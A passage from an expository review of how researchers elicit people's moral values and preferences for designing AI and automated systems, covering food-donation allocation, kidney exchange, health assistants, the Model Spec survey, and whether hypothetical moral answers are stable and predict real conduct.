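All these methods depend on people knowing why they judge as they do. Ruth may have said "no" because the word "doctor" reminded her of a bad week in hospital, and only afterwards given privacy as a more respectable reason. If so, a designer who protects her privacy won't have addressed her real objection.

Klingefjord and colleagues reply that it is difficult to fake the details on a values card. They argue that only someone who regularly acts on a value knows what to look out for when doing so, which is why the chatbot asks about real decisions. This is a fair answer to the concern that people will repeat slogans, but it works less well when the chatbot supplies the details. The "Religious Adherence" card lists "feelings of loyalty and blessing", neither of which the participant had mentioned in the chat. When asked whether the card reflected what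 she valued, she still answered "Yes exactly" before adding her condition about other religions. Agreeing with a fluent summary is much easier than producing one. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that a chatbot can also change the views it asks about.

Using Scheffler's view, Liscio and colleagues could instead reply that a value that influenced a decision should appear in the deliberation behind it. But the survey asked participants for reasons after they had divided their points, so their answers may defend the decision rather than describe that deliberation. Liscio and colleagues are more cautious in their 2023 framework, where they accept that people are often unaware of their values and propose that software should help them reflect, for example by asking what led them to a particular choice. A reason Ruth finds this way may not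 have caused her first verdict, but it can still be the better guide for a designer, provided she stands by it when she considers what it would mean for other cases.

There is also direct evidence that people have some insight into their choices. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* compared the weights people said they gave to each feature of the options with the weights that best fitted their actual choices. The average correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across studies. Between a third and a half of participants also correctly described the whole method they had used to choose, two to three times as many as expected by chance. This counts against the idea that stated reasons are mostly invention. However, the experiments were controlled and listed the features clearly, and people may find it harder to explain a verdict on a moral dilemma.

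A tool can check a stated reason by asking about cases where that reason should affect the answer. If Ruth's reason is privacy, she should accept a message that asks the doctor to call her but doesn't mention her medicine. If she rejects that message but would accept a report that she chooses to send by pressing a button, she probably cares more about staying in control. If she rejects both, the interviewer should ask her again, and the designer should not yet base any design on her first answer.

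## Tools used in the design of particular systems

After collecting people's choices and reasons, designers still have to use them to make decisions about a system. Researchers have built tools for several such decisions: which organisation or patient to prioritise, how a health assistant should treat a particular user, what rule a robot should follow, and whether to build a system. Most of these projects changed only a prototype or a simulation.

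### Who should get the food

412 Food Rescue, a US non-profit, passes on donated food. When a shop offers food, a dispatcher picks one of several hundred recipient organisations, and a volunteer drives the food there. Sending it to the nearest pantry saves the volunteer time, but a pantry farther away may serve poorer people. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) asked the people involved to design an algorithm for this choice. In their method, *WeBuildAI*, each stakeholder builds a computer model of their own views, and the models vote on their behalf.

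A participant builds a model by comparing pairs of possible recipients for a food donation. One pantry might be ten minutes away, in a fairly well-off neighbourhood, and have received food last week. Another might be 25 minutes away, in a poor neighbourhood, and have received nothing for six weeks. The participant picks the one that should get the donation, and a program fits weights to the answers. Participants can also write their own scoring rule and compare it with the fitted model.

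*Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024), a later paper that reuses the models, covers 18 stakeholders and lists eight factors. Four describe the recipient and its neighbourhood: the organisation's size, local access to food, median household income and the poverty rate. The others are travel time, weeks since the last donation, the number of donations in the past three months, and whether the donated food is a common or uncommon type. Another reanalysis, *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), uses 45 comparisons from each of 19 participants and leaves out the type of food.

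The participants were donors, volunteers, staff and representatives of recipient organisations, so the imagined cases resembled decisions they already knew. This may explain why their answers were easy to model. Many answered up to 100 comparisons. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), by Noothigattu and colleagues, reports that the fitted models predicted choices between pairs with roughly 90 per cent accuracy. Even a model this accurate can put the wrong organisation first, because with hundreds of recipients, first place often depends on close comparisons, which are the hardest to predict.

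### How the models vote

For each new donation, every stakeholder's model ranks the possible recipients, and a program combines the rankings with a *Borda count*. Each model gives a recipient one point for every recipient ranked below it, and the recipient with the most points wins. For example, if the models of a volunteer, a donor and a recipient organisation rank four pantries, each model gives three points to its first choice and none to its last.

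| Voter | Pantry A | Pantry B | Pantry C | Pantry D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Donor | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Recipient organisation | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | **7** | 4 | 1 |

Two of the three voters prefer pantry A, but B wins because everyone ranks it first or second, while one voter ranks A last. A Borda count tends to favour compromises like this, which is one reason to use it when the same groups have to keep working together.

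However, the result depends on which options are on the list. If pantries C and D are closed that day, A gets two points and B gets one, so A wins even though no voter has changed their mind about A and B. A designer therefore has to decide which recipients count as candidates for each donation, for example only those that are open and can store the food.

A ranking also doesn't show how strongly people object. If the recipient organisation ranked A last because A has been throwing donated food away, the designer may want to rule A out before the vote, as in the value dams and flows method. Designers must also decide how much each group should count. If ten volunteers and two recipient organisations take part and every model has one vote, the outcome will lean towards short drives.

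The summary of *WeBuildAI* reports that participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs. The 90 per cent accuracy is stronger evidence, because people can feel well represented by a model that would surprise them in some cases. *WeBuildAI* also reports that taking part made people more aware of how algorithms work, and that the resulting algorithm distributed donations better and made the process fairer. The distribution figures come from running a prototype of the algorithm on past donations, so they do not show what happened to later deliveries.

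The project also revealed inconsistencies in how the organisation had been making decisions. An organisation can benefit from finding these even if it never uses the algorithm. For example, if dispatchers discover that one of them favours short drives and another favours poor neighbourhoods, they can agree on a policy themselves.

### One model for a crowd of drivers and pedestrians

Noothigattu and colleagues had earlier applied the same idea to self-driving cars. They used answers from the Moral Machine to fit a model for each of about 1.3 million users. Running so many models in the moment before a crash would be impractical, so the researchers averaged them into one in advance. The car would then need to score each possible outcome only once.

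Averaging gives more influence to voters whose models have larger gaps between scores, while a Borda count gives every voter the same influence but ignores how much anyone cares. Suppose two voters' models score outcome X one point above outcome Y, and a third voter's model scores Y five points above X. Y wins by one point on average, but X wins the Borda count by two votes to one. Averaging is attractive if the third voter really has more at stake, but the larger gap may only reflect more consistent answers.

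The individual models were also uncertain. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* reports an average of roughly 14 comparisons per voter, which Noothigattu and colleagues say may be too few for accurate models. They also worry that some users knew little about the dilemmas or answered in a hurry. To make better use of the data, they linked the models so that millions of answers helped to estimate each one, which improved the predictions. Linking probably also makes the models of people with unusual views more like everyone else's, since the program uses other voters' answers to fill the gaps in theirs.

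The result demonstrates a method, but no car maker has adopted it as the rule for a vehicle. The food service's designers got more reliable individual models from a few dozen people who knew the problem and answered up to 100 questions each than the vehicle study got from a huge crowd who answered about a dozen each.

### Breaking ties between kidney patients

Some patients who need a kidney have a relative or friend who is willing to donate but incompatible. In a kidney exchange, two or more of these patient-donor pairs swap donors. A program searches the pool for the set of swaps that gives the most transplants, and often finds several sets that give the same number but help different patients.

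Freedman and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used public judgements to choose between these sets. They first asked people which features of a patient ought to matter, then asked other respondents which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in age, alcohol consumption and general health, with two levels for each factor, which gave eight kinds of patient and 28 possible pairs. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the choices to give each kind of patient a score.

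Suppose the program can arrange ten kidney transplants in two ways that differ only in the last patient, a 30-year-old or a 70-year-old. If the younger patient has a higher score, the program chooses the arrangement that includes them. It would choose the other arrangement if that one allowed an eleventh transplant, because the scores only break ties. The public's judgements therefore cannot reduce the number of people who get a kidney.

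Scores that only break ties can still make a large difference to some patients. In simulated exchanges, people with low scores received kidneys less often than when the program ignored the scores. A patient who loses most ties waits much longer. Freedman and colleagues also found that the exact scores mattered little as long as the order of the patients stayed the same. This helps designers of tie-breaking tools, because they can learn an order from fewer answers than precise weights would require.

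The study combined everyone's answers into one set of scores instead of producing a model for each person, as the food project did. It also changed only a simulated exchange. The people running a real one would need to decide whether drinking should count at all, and a high average score for light drinkers can't answer that question.

### A health assistant for one user

Allocation tools have to combine many people's views, whereas a personal assistant needs more detailed information about one user's views. In 2023, five bachelor's students at Delft University of Technology each built an interface for a *behaviour-support agent*, a program that helps people keep to goals such as drinking more water. The projects lasted about eight weeks, and each interface's main test had about 15 participants, so the figures are imprecise.

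The students used the same four situations. Each tempts the user to give up a healthy habit: soda at a party, a film on a rainy evening when the user had planned to run, fast food with friends, or a work deadline at bedtime. The tool asks how each option affects values such as health, enjoyment, comfort and social acceptance. A good agent should learn, for example, that its user likes water at home but feels awkward asking for it at a party.

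In *Eliciting Personal Values through Isolation Questioning*, Mendez (2023) used illustrated screens to ask about one option at a time, such as whether it is socially acceptable to drink water. Krupskis (2023) also used illustrated screens in *Designing Graphical User Interface To Elicit Personal Values*, but asked for comparisons, such as whether drinking water is more acceptable than drinking soda. Kastelein (2023) used a text chatbot to ask about one option at a time in *Evaluating the Accuracy of User Values Elicited through a Textual Interface*. A fourth student tried comparisons in text, and Voorneveld tested spoken questions in *The accuracy of an audio interface designed for value elicitation*.

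The four situations give 14 combinations of a situation and a value. It takes 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 isolated questions to cover each combination's two options in general and in the tempting setting. Because a comparison covers both options at once, 28 comparisons are enough.

A program stores the answers in a *behaviour tree*, a diagram that links each option to the values it affects. Each link has a weight from −10 (very negative) to +10 (very positive), in steps of five. If a user finds drinking water slightly unpleasant in general, the link from drinking water to enjoyment has a weight of −5. If she finds it very unpleasant at a party, the program adds a link from the party with a weight of −5, and the two weights add up to −10. The agent can therefore distinguish her usual view of drinking water from the effect of the party.

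Comparisons fit this diagram badly because they give the gap between two options but not the position of each, so the positions in Krupskis's program are guesses. If a user says that water is much more enjoyable than soda, the program gives water +10 and soda −10, even though she may enjoy both. In the isolated version, users give both positions directly, which takes twice as many questions but avoids confusing liking a drink less with disliking it.

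The wording of the situations causes another problem. Before Krupskis's participants compared the drinks at the party, they read, "You are a huge fan of soda". In the restaurant situation, they were told that the healthy meal was extremely expensive and then asked how expensive healthy food was in that setting. Some answers may therefore describe the imagined character or repeat the text. A designer could avoid this by describing only the party and letting participants supply their own tastes.

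To test accuracy, the students showed participants their trees and asked them to correct any wrong weights. The students also tried one another's interfaces, with four students using each one. The table gives the average number of corrections per person and the total size of those corrections in points.

| Interface | Corrections in the main test | Total size of corrections | Corrections by the students |
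|---|---|---|---|
| Graphical, isolated questions | 1.33 | 8.00 | 3.5 |
| Graphical, comparisons | 5.33 | 36.87 | 8 |
| Text, isolated questions | 5.07 | 30.87 | 6.5 |
| Text, comparisons | 0.80 | 9.67 | 6.75 |
| Audio, isolated questions | 3.60 | 13.50 | 0.5 |

In the main test, isolated questions did better on the graphical interface and comparisons did better in text. Krupskis found no convincing explanation in the questions and suspects the procedure caused the difference. Participants who used the text comparisons checked their trees alone, while those who used the graphical comparisons had a student present. In trial runs, people left alone said sooner that they were satisfied.

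The last column supports this suspicion. When the students used the text comparisons, they made 6.75 corrections on average, more than eight times as many as other participants. They understood the trees and had a reason to check them. Kastelein points out that they were also far from neutral, since they had built the project together. But a difference this large suggests that a low number of corrections can mean that participants did not check the trees carefully.

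Faulty records also raised the number of corrections in Kastelein's study. In three cases the program failed to store some answers, and when she asked for them again during the check, they counted as corrections. Her 15 participants also included the four other students. Without them, the average falls from 5.07 corrections to about 4.5.

A designer could measure how carefully users check their trees by planting mistakes in them. Suppose a program changes ten weights at random before showing a user her tree, and she notices four. She probably notices about 40 per cent of the real mistakes too. If she also corrects two real mistakes, the tree probably had about five to begin with. The estimate is crude, because planted mistakes may be easier to spot than real ones, but it is better than assuming that she approves of every weight she doesn't correct.

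Participants' comments showed limits of the format. One disliked running so much that they had already given it the lowest score, so they could not record that rain made it worse. Another would have rated watching films as very bad for health in the long run but left the weight at zero because a single film does no harm. An agent planning a year would therefore need different answers from this person than one planning a single evening. Mendez also noticed that some people misread the questions when there were many, and suggests repeating the situation's details on every screen.

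The students measured ease of use with the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, with an average of about 68. The graphical version with isolated questions averaged 86, the graphical version with comparisons 78, and the text chatbot 69. People found the chatbot easy enough to use but did not expect to use it often. Several participants across the projects found the questions tiring or dull, which matters for an agent that is supposed to update its model whenever the user's life changes.

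None of these interfaces controlled a working agent. The graphical ones were clickable mock-ups, and the students never tested whether an assistant with a corrected tree gave better advice. Their work does show that users can inspect a model of their values and object to particular parts of it. Every participant in Kastelein's study changed at least one weight, so an agent that skipped this step would have started with at least one weight its user considered wrong.

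### Choosing a moral theory for a machine

A more ambitious way to fit a machine to its user is to find out which moral theory the user holds. Rautenbach and Keet designed a model called Genet that would let a robot's owner select one, though few owners would know which to select. The options include utilitarianism (do whatever has the best consequences overall), deontology (follow moral duties even when breaking them would have better results), egoism (pursue your own interests) and divine command theory (do what God commands).

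In a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, *Developing a Tool for Eliciting Users’ Moral Theories for Automated Moral Agents*, Seakgwa (2024) tried to infer which moral theory a user would choose by asking easier questions. He built three prototypes. In the first, users rated how far they agreed with 34 general statements from psychological questionnaires. In the second, they rated 31 short situations involving values such as care, fairness and loyalty. In the third, they read six thought experiments and picked the principle they would apply to each.

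The second prototype took the most steps to get from a participant's answers to an ethical theory. It averaged the ratings for each value and put the averages into a formula from earlier research that predicts how willing a person is to sacrifice one individual to save several. The formula starts at 3.25, subtracts 0.21 times the care score, 0.16 times the sanctity score, 0.09 times the fairness score and 0.04 times the authority score, then adds 0.04 times the loyalty score. One participant scored 2.66 for care, 1.8 for sanctity, 3.6 for fairness, 2.6 for authority and 1.0 for loyalty, which gives 2.01. The program classified this person as a utilitarian.

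That label depends heavily on the cut-off. Seakgwa first tried the average from the earlier research, 2.70, but this produced implausibly few utilitarians, so he lowered it by one standard deviation to 1.58. The final program classified five of the nine people who used this prototype as utilitarians. All nine scored between 1.26 and 2.16, so none would have met the original cut-off. Adjusting a threshold until the groups look reasonable is understandable in a prototype, but it makes the group sizes weak evidence about the users.

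Forty people tried the prototypes, and 20 finished the whole study. Of those 20, three used the first prototype, nine the second and eight the third. Most were computer science students. They then judged new situations and rated plain descriptions of the four theories so that Seakgwa could check whether the labels matched.

The labels did not match well. In the second prototype, three of the five people labelled utilitarian scored highest for utilitarianism on the new situations. None of the four labelled deontologist scored highest for deontology alone, though one had a tie. That is three clear matches out of nine, compared with about two expected from guessing among four theories. Across all three prototypes, only two of the main correlations between the program's scores and the checks were statistically significant, and one of those was based on three people.

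The groups were so small that the study could reliably detect only very strong correlations, of about 0.9. It therefore cannot show which prototype is best, or that none could work. The programs labelled both moral philosophers who took part as utilitarians, which fitted fairly well. One identified as probably a permissive rule utilitarian, and the other as holding a utilitarian form of virtue ethics or ethics of care. But both had already thought about which theory they hold.

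Seakgwa's other explanation is that most people do not have a single moral theory. Some answers to the thought experiments support this. Three participants chose the utilitarian principle all six times, but one chose egoism four times and utilitarianism twice, and another chose deontology three times, utilitarianism twice and egoism once. The program gave each person one label, so a robot would treat someone who mixed three principles as if she always followed the one she chose most often. Recording all of her choices, and asking which features of a case made her switch, would give a designer more information.

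All three prototypes in the thesis scored above 70 on the System Usability Scale. However, ease of use is not a good measure of an elicitation tool, because a person can find the tool clear and easy to use and still receive a label that predicts her judgements poorly. Like the Delft projects, the project ended with prototypes, and no robot acted on the results.

### Rules from ethicists' cases

*GenEth: A General Ethical Dilemma Analyzer* (2018), by computer scientist Michael Anderson and philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, describes a program that starts from verdicts on particular dilemmas instead of a fixed ethical theory. An ethicist enters a dilemma with two possible actions, records how far each action satisfies or violates the relevant duties, and marks which action is right. The program then looks for a rule that agrees with all the verdicts so far.

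In a simplified version, the home assistant chooses between informing the doctor and respecting the patient's refusal of a dose. The two duties are preventing harm and respecting autonomy. The numbers measure how much better or worse informing the doctor does on each duty than respecting the refusal does.

| Medicine refused | Preventing harm | Respecting autonomy | Ethicist's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
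| Painkiller | +1 | −2 | Respect the refusal |
| Insulin | +3 | −2 | Inform the doctor |
| Blood-pressure drug | +2 | −2 | Not yet judged |

The program begins with the broadest rule, "always inform the doctor", which the painkiller case contradicts. It then narrows the rule just enough to fit both verdicts, giving "inform the doctor if this is at least two points better at preventing harm". The new rule implies that the assistant should report a refused blood-pressure drug, a case no ethicist has considered. An ethicist who disagrees can enter that case with the opposite verdict, and the program will raise the threshold to three.

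This makes the method easier to check than a set of fitted weights, because the designer can read the rule, see which case led to each condition, and look for situations where it gives a bad answer. The method also depends entirely on the scores. An ethicist who thinks that reporting a refusal violates autonomy only slightly would enter −1 instead of −2, and two experts could reach the same verdict through different scores. The method also assumes that the experts' verdicts are consistent, so they have to settle any real disagreement through discussion before the program can continue.

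To test the rules, the Andersons gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about cases in four fields. The ethicists' answers matched the program's in 123 of 140 instances (88 per cent). That agreement is high, but it comes from only five people and depends heavily on the choice of cases. Ethicists would easily agree on cases like the painkiller and insulin ones, while most of the difficulty lies in cases like the blood-pressure drug.

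The Andersons have demonstrated a rule for medication reminders on Nao, a small humanoid robot. Their work came closer to a working machine than the student projects did, though it was still a laboratory demonstration. The rule reflects what ethicists think patients are owed, so a designer would need a different tool to find out whether patients agree.

### Whether to build a system at all

*Particip-AI* (Mun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) asked members of the public to imagine uses of AI and decide whether anyone should develop them, whereas the tools described so far start from the assumption that somebody will build the system. The survey described two fictional technologies. Tech-X could hold conversations, write and make pictures, much like the chatbots of the time. Tech-X 10 was a version from five to ten years in the future, with expert knowledge and access to the internet and other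 devices.

Participants listed tasks for both technologies and chose the one they thought would change most. They described how using AI for this task could benefit people, how someone could misuse the application, and what would happen if it worked badly. They then imagined that nobody had developed the application and described who would lose and who would gain. After rating the size of each effect, they said whether the application should exist, how confident they were, and how many other people they thought would agree.

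The researchers recruited equal numbers from five ethnic groups and two age groups in the United States, and 295 people answered, taking a median of 25 minutes. When asked about the application they had chosen, 83 per cent said that developers should build it. This figure is hard to compare with ordinary surveys because people were judging their own ideas. In the later survey by Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues, in which the researchers chose the applications, average support was about the same for personal health tools but only 59 per cent for professional uses.

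A designer can learn more from participants' written answers than from their verdicts. Two participants who considered AI that helps with buying groceries both saw that people would lose some assistance without it. One supported it, but the other opposed it because shopping makes people "go outside and interact in society". A tool that arranges for neighbours to shop together might satisfy both.

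People's ideas also changed with the technology. Only 0.3 per cent of the tasks they listed for Tech-X concerned society-wide problems, compared with 8.7 per cent for Tech-X 10. When they considered misuse, 35 per cent mentioned social or psychological harm, such as manipulation and misinformation. The most common benefit they saw in leaving an application undeveloped, mentioned by 43 per cent, was that people would keep growing and learning, often because they would depend less on technology.

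Mun and colleagues then tested which ratings best predicted the verdicts. The rated harm of not developing an application was most strongly linked to support for it (coefficient 0.27), and the rated benefit of not developing it was most strongly linked to opposition (−0.20). They conclude that imagining a world without the application reveals more about people's views than imagining a world with it.

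This idea is plausible, and few other tools include the question, but the order of the survey may have produced part of the result. Participants described the world without the application immediately before giving their verdict. The final question also asked them to consider "the harms of it not being developed" before deciding, and did not mention the benefits of leaving it undeveloped. Randomizing the order of the two worlds and using neutral wording would show how much of the effect remains.

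General attitudes also had a strong influence. Among people who opposed their chosen application, 55 per cent also thought that Tech-X should not exist, compared with 14 per cent of all participants. Many of them were probably judging AI more than its use in groceries or transport. A company deciding whether to build one product needs to separate objections to the product from objections to AI, for example by asking people what change to the product would alter their answer.

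Three researchers read about a quarter of the written answers and drew up categories, and GPT-4 then sorted the rest into them. On a sample that people had also sorted, GPT-4's agreement with them ranged from moderate to very high, depending on the question. This method makes long written answers practical in a survey of several hundred people, though a designer should read the original answers before acting on a rare objection.

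The survey produced a list of uses, harms and reasons, but no company had agreed to build or abandon anything in response. A list suits the early stage the survey was designed for, when identifying overlooked harms is more useful than taking a vote. However, it also means nobody has tested whether the method leads to better decisions about what to build.

### How a general assistant should behave

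OpenAI describes how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. In 2025, the company surveyed more than 1,000 people in different countries and described the results in *Collective Alignment: Public Input on Our Model Spec*. Participants saw requests on which people's values differ, ranked several possible replies, and explained their preferences.

OpenAI compared these rankings with what the Model Spec would recommend and found that the two mostly agreed. Where they differed, staff looked at the reasons, turned some of them into proposed changes, and adopted some of these. The answers therefore changed the written rules for a product that millions of people already used. The published evidence doesn't show this for any of the other projects here.

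Participants had limited influence. They could rank only the replies they saw, so they could express a preference for some other reply only in their explanations. OpenAI also chose the requests and decided which disagreements to act on. In the food project, by contrast, the stakeholders' models voted on each donation, and a dispatcher would have known the result even if they ignored it.

Changing a written rule is also only the first step towards changing a chatbot. Suppose participants want it to present both sides of a political dispute, and the company adds a rule saying so. The model still has to learn the rule in training and apply it to disputes the survey didn't cover. To test whether the survey made a difference, the company could ask a new group of people to rank replies from before and after the change, without telling them which are which.

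## Whether hypothetical answers are stable and match conduct

Suppose a patient tells an interviewing program that her home AI assistant should inform her doctor whenever she misses a dose of insulin. A designer who builds this into the assistant assumes three things: that she would give the same answer next month, that the answer matches what she would do or want if she really missed a dose, and that the interface did not create the view it recorded. Any of these assumptions can fail while the others hold. For example, she might give the same answer for years but switch the reports off the first time one is sent.

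### The same questions over two weeks

Most tools ask each question once, so the designer cannot tell whether the answer would change. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, repeated some questions up to 20 times. Online participants made 60 choices between pairs of imaginary kidney patients in each session, for up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared once in every session in the first study and twice in every session in the second. The program shuffled the order of the patients and their features to make the repeats harder to spot. The analysis covers 19 people from the first study and 52 from the second, all of whom gave at least 300 answers.

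Three of the six repeated pairs in the second study were easy, and people gave their own usual answer to these at least 99 per cent of the time. In one, the first patient stood to gain 20 years of life and had two elderly dependents, while the second stood to gain five years and had none. On the three hard pairs, people gave their usual answer 86 to 88 per cent of the time. In one of these, people chose between a patient with a dependent and a longer wait and a patient who would live ten years longer with the kidney, and the group split 53 to 47. Only 5 of the 52 participants answered all six pairs the same way every time.

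These percentages make people look steadier than they are, because even someone who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would match their own more frequent answer about 59 per cent of the time. A designer who asks once needs to know how often a second survey would give a different answer. The averages and spreads that Boerstler and colleagues report suggest this would happen about one time in five on the hard pairs.

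Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes, since answers that departed from a person's usual choice took longer than the others, with a median of 8 seconds against 6 on each of the hard pairs. The amount of information on the screen doesn't seem to explain them either, since one of the easy pairs also differed on all five features. The best predictor was how close the two patients' scores were under a weighted sum that Boerstler and colleagues fitted to each person's choices. People changed their answers most when the scores were nearly equal. This is awkward for adaptive questioning, which often relies on close calls to find where a person draws the line.

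The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session and used it to predict a choice for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, models from two sessions by the same person agreed on 79.6 per cent of pairs, while models of two different people agreed on 73.4 per cent. These figures are not directly comparable, because the models of different people drew on all their sessions, whereas each session model was fitted to only 60 answers, and models fitted to so few answers disagree partly by chance. Even for a simulated respondent who followed one fixed rule without error, the session models agreed on only 88.6 per cent of pairs. By that measure, more than half of the disagreement between a person's sessions comes from the fitting, and the rest comes from the person's own inconsistency.

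### A changed mind or random error

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar experiment with more people. They analysed 404 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, again with six repeated pairs of kidney patients among 60. People changed their answers between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair, and most often when each patient had the advantage on several features. Another 823 people passed the attention checks but completed fewer than three sessions. If those who stayed were more conscientious, the true rates of changed answers are higher.

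A designer should treat a changed mind differently from a random error. The assistant should follow the patient's new view if she has thought again about being watched, but ignore Tuesday's answers if she was just tired that day. The researchers looked for signs of each by splitting participants at the median, once by how consistently they answered the repeated pairs and once by how closely the models fitted to successive sessions agreed.

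| Repeated answers | Models from session to session | People | What changed over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steadier | Steadier | 147 | They relied more and more on their most important feature |
| Steadier | Less steady | 49 | The same, but they began by using more features |
| Less steady | Steadier | 55 | Little; they used many features throughout |
| Less steady | Less steady | 153 | The weights on the features kept shifting |

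The groups are split at the median, so their sizes don't show how common instability is. People who came to rely on one feature may have been worn out by 60 questions a session, which would make their early answers the better guide, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, which would favour the late ones. *Moral Change or Noise?* concludes that even two weeks of choices alone cannot show which explanation is right for an individual, because they don't record why the person changed.

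Models fitted to each individual were wrong 16 percentage points more often for people with the least stable answers than for those with the most stable. Random errors in people's answers would produce such a gap even if nobody's values had changed, because no model can predict them. Better evidence of real change is that a model trained on one session with someone whose answers were unstable usually became less accurate as that person answered more questions after that session. Random errors alone would keep the error rate high but constant, rather than rising.

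The order of the answers can also help distinguish a changed mind from noise. Suppose the patient answers a question about a missed blood-pressure pill in six sessions. "No, no, no, yes, yes, yes" suggests that she changed her mind, while "no, yes, yes, no, yes, no" suggests noise. But three yeses and three noes can be arranged in 20 ways, two of which have a single switch, so a random order would have a single switch one time in ten. If her answers to a related question about painkillers also split three and three with a single switch, chance is a poor explanation, because random orders would produce both switches only one time in a hundred. Asking a question twice in the same session also helps, because someone who contradicts herself within ten minutes has probably not revised her values.

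### How people explain their choices

People who talk through their decisions reveal some of the reasoning that repeated choices don't show. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should get a kidney. Participants said which features of a patient were relevant, chose between pairs of patients, and explained their choices. Some ranked the features, some dropped features to simplify the comparison, and some awarded points for each advantage. Ten used thresholds or otherwise gave a feature a weight that did not rise evenly with its amount.

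A person with such a rule can look inconsistent when she isn't. Suppose she counts dependents only when the two patients would gain about the same number of years. If the pairs in one session happened to be close on years gained, a weighted sum fitted to her answers would put a large weight on dependents. In another session with wider gaps, the weight would be small. To the designer, her priorities would seem to have shifted between sessions, although her rule had stayed the same. This is another reason for caution about the finding that people's models change over time.

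Four of the 20 participants changed their opinions during the interview, apparently because they were working out their views as they talked. Six lacked confidence in some of their decisions, and some of those six said that more information about the patients might change their minds. Their uncertainty is harder to fit into a choice model, because a forced choice records their answers as if they were sure. If an unsure participant answers differently a week later, she may have filled in the missing details differently.

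Of the 20 participants, 13 thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, but 17 wanted it used cautiously and with considerable human oversight. The sample is small, and no participant was deciding about an actual patient. The study can show that some people reason in ways a weighted sum leaves out, but it gives only a rough idea of how many do.

### Real mice and imaginary ones

A patient could answer hypothetical questions consistently and still act differently in the real situation. This is difficult to test because researchers cannot put people in danger to see whether others act as they predicted. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) used mice instead in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*. Students at Ghent University first rated ten imagined dilemmas about harming one person to save several. One to two weeks later, 192 of them came to a laboratory one at a time and saw an electroshock machine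 wired to two cages, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. The experimenter told them that the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless they pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse received a shock, but the students learned this only afterwards. Another 83 students read about the same situation and said what they would do.

Thirty-four per cent of the students who only imagined the mice said they would leave the button alone, but only 16 per cent of those who stood in front of the cages did so. Some students suspected a trick, but only 12 were certain of one, and excluding them did not change the results. In virtual-reality studies that Bostyn and colleagues cite, people were also more willing to sacrifice one to save several than they were on paper. However, nobody had tested whether choices in virtual reality are closer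 to real conduct than answers on paper.

The ten dilemmas also seemed to predict students' imagined choices better than their real ones. Among students who imagined the mice, the odds of saying they would press the button were 2.14 times as high for each step up in preference for saving the greater number. Among students who faced real mice, the odds of pressing it were 1.35 times as high per step, which was not statistically significant. However, the students in this second group who had favoured saving the greater number in the dilemmas doubted their decision less and were less uncomfortable about it.

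Several psychologists disputed the conclusion drawn from these results. Evans and Brandt (2019), in *Comparing the Effects of Hypothetical Moral Preferences on Real-Life and Hypothetical Behavior*, pointed out that a significant link for imagined mice and a non-significant link for real mice need not differ from each other, and they found no significant difference when they tested for one directly. For the real mice, the published figures imply a 95 per cent range of about 0.7 to 2.7, which includes both no link and a link as strong as the one for imagined mice. In their reply, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) concede that the study was too small to compare the two links, but maintain that it was large enough to detect a strong link for real mice if one existed.

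Plunkett and Greene (2019) objected to how the dilemmas were scored. The students gave separate ratings to sacrificing one person and to refusing to do so, while the button offered a choice between the two. Subtracting one rating from the other measures which option a student preferred, and this difference did predict the real decision, though with only marginal significance. Bostyn and Roets reply that subtraction discards information and that their analysis already included both ratings. Either way, a designer who wants to predict choices has reason to ask people to choose between options rather than rate each one.

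A more basic limit is that no student faced both the imagined mice and the real ones. The experiment compares what one group did with what another said they would do, and it compares what individuals did with their answers about quite different cases, such as harming a person to save several others. It doesn't show how well a person's answer about these mice would have predicted their own choice, which would be more useful to know for the home assistant.

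### Volunteers with electrodes

A later experiment replaced the mice with people. According to *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 participants had to decide whether two people working with the researchers or a third would receive a painful electric shock. The shocks were real but safe. In *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, Bostyn explains that participants had answered traditional dilemmas two weeks earlier, and that redirecting the shock meant walking up to the third person and pressing a button on that person's shoulder.

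This time, the earlier answers did predict conduct. The research paper calls the link moderate, while Bostyn's essay calls it "only very modest". Either way, a designer could use the answers to estimate how a group would lean but would often be wrong about an individual.

Participants then watched the shocks and faced the same decision again. About a third switched, mostly to spread the harm fairly. One explained, "I consciously decided to do the opposite of what I had done before." Bostyn adds that the researchers could not predict a person's second decision from the first. This is consistent with only a third switching, because if 80 per cent of people redirected the shock each time and the two decisions were unrelated, 32 per cent would switch.

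These real people are evening out harm from one case to the next, as Flanigan and Si suspected respondents of doing across imagined crashes. A respondent to a kidney survey could do the same by favouring the older patient because the younger one got the previous kidney.

Participants also gave reasons that the standard dilemmas leave out. Some thought the pair should take the shock because pain was easier to bear in company. Others did not want to be responsible for choosing any victim. A tool that varied only the number of people at risk would have missed both.

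### Survey choices and Swiss referendums

Hypothetical choices can come close to real votes. Until 2003, many Swiss municipalities held referendums on which immigrants should become citizens. In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) used the results as a benchmark for surveys about hypothetical immigrants. They tried several survey formats and estimated how much each attribute of an applicant, such as country of origin, changed the chance of approval. The most accurate format, which showed respondents two immigrants side by side, gave estimates within two percentage points of the real effects on average.

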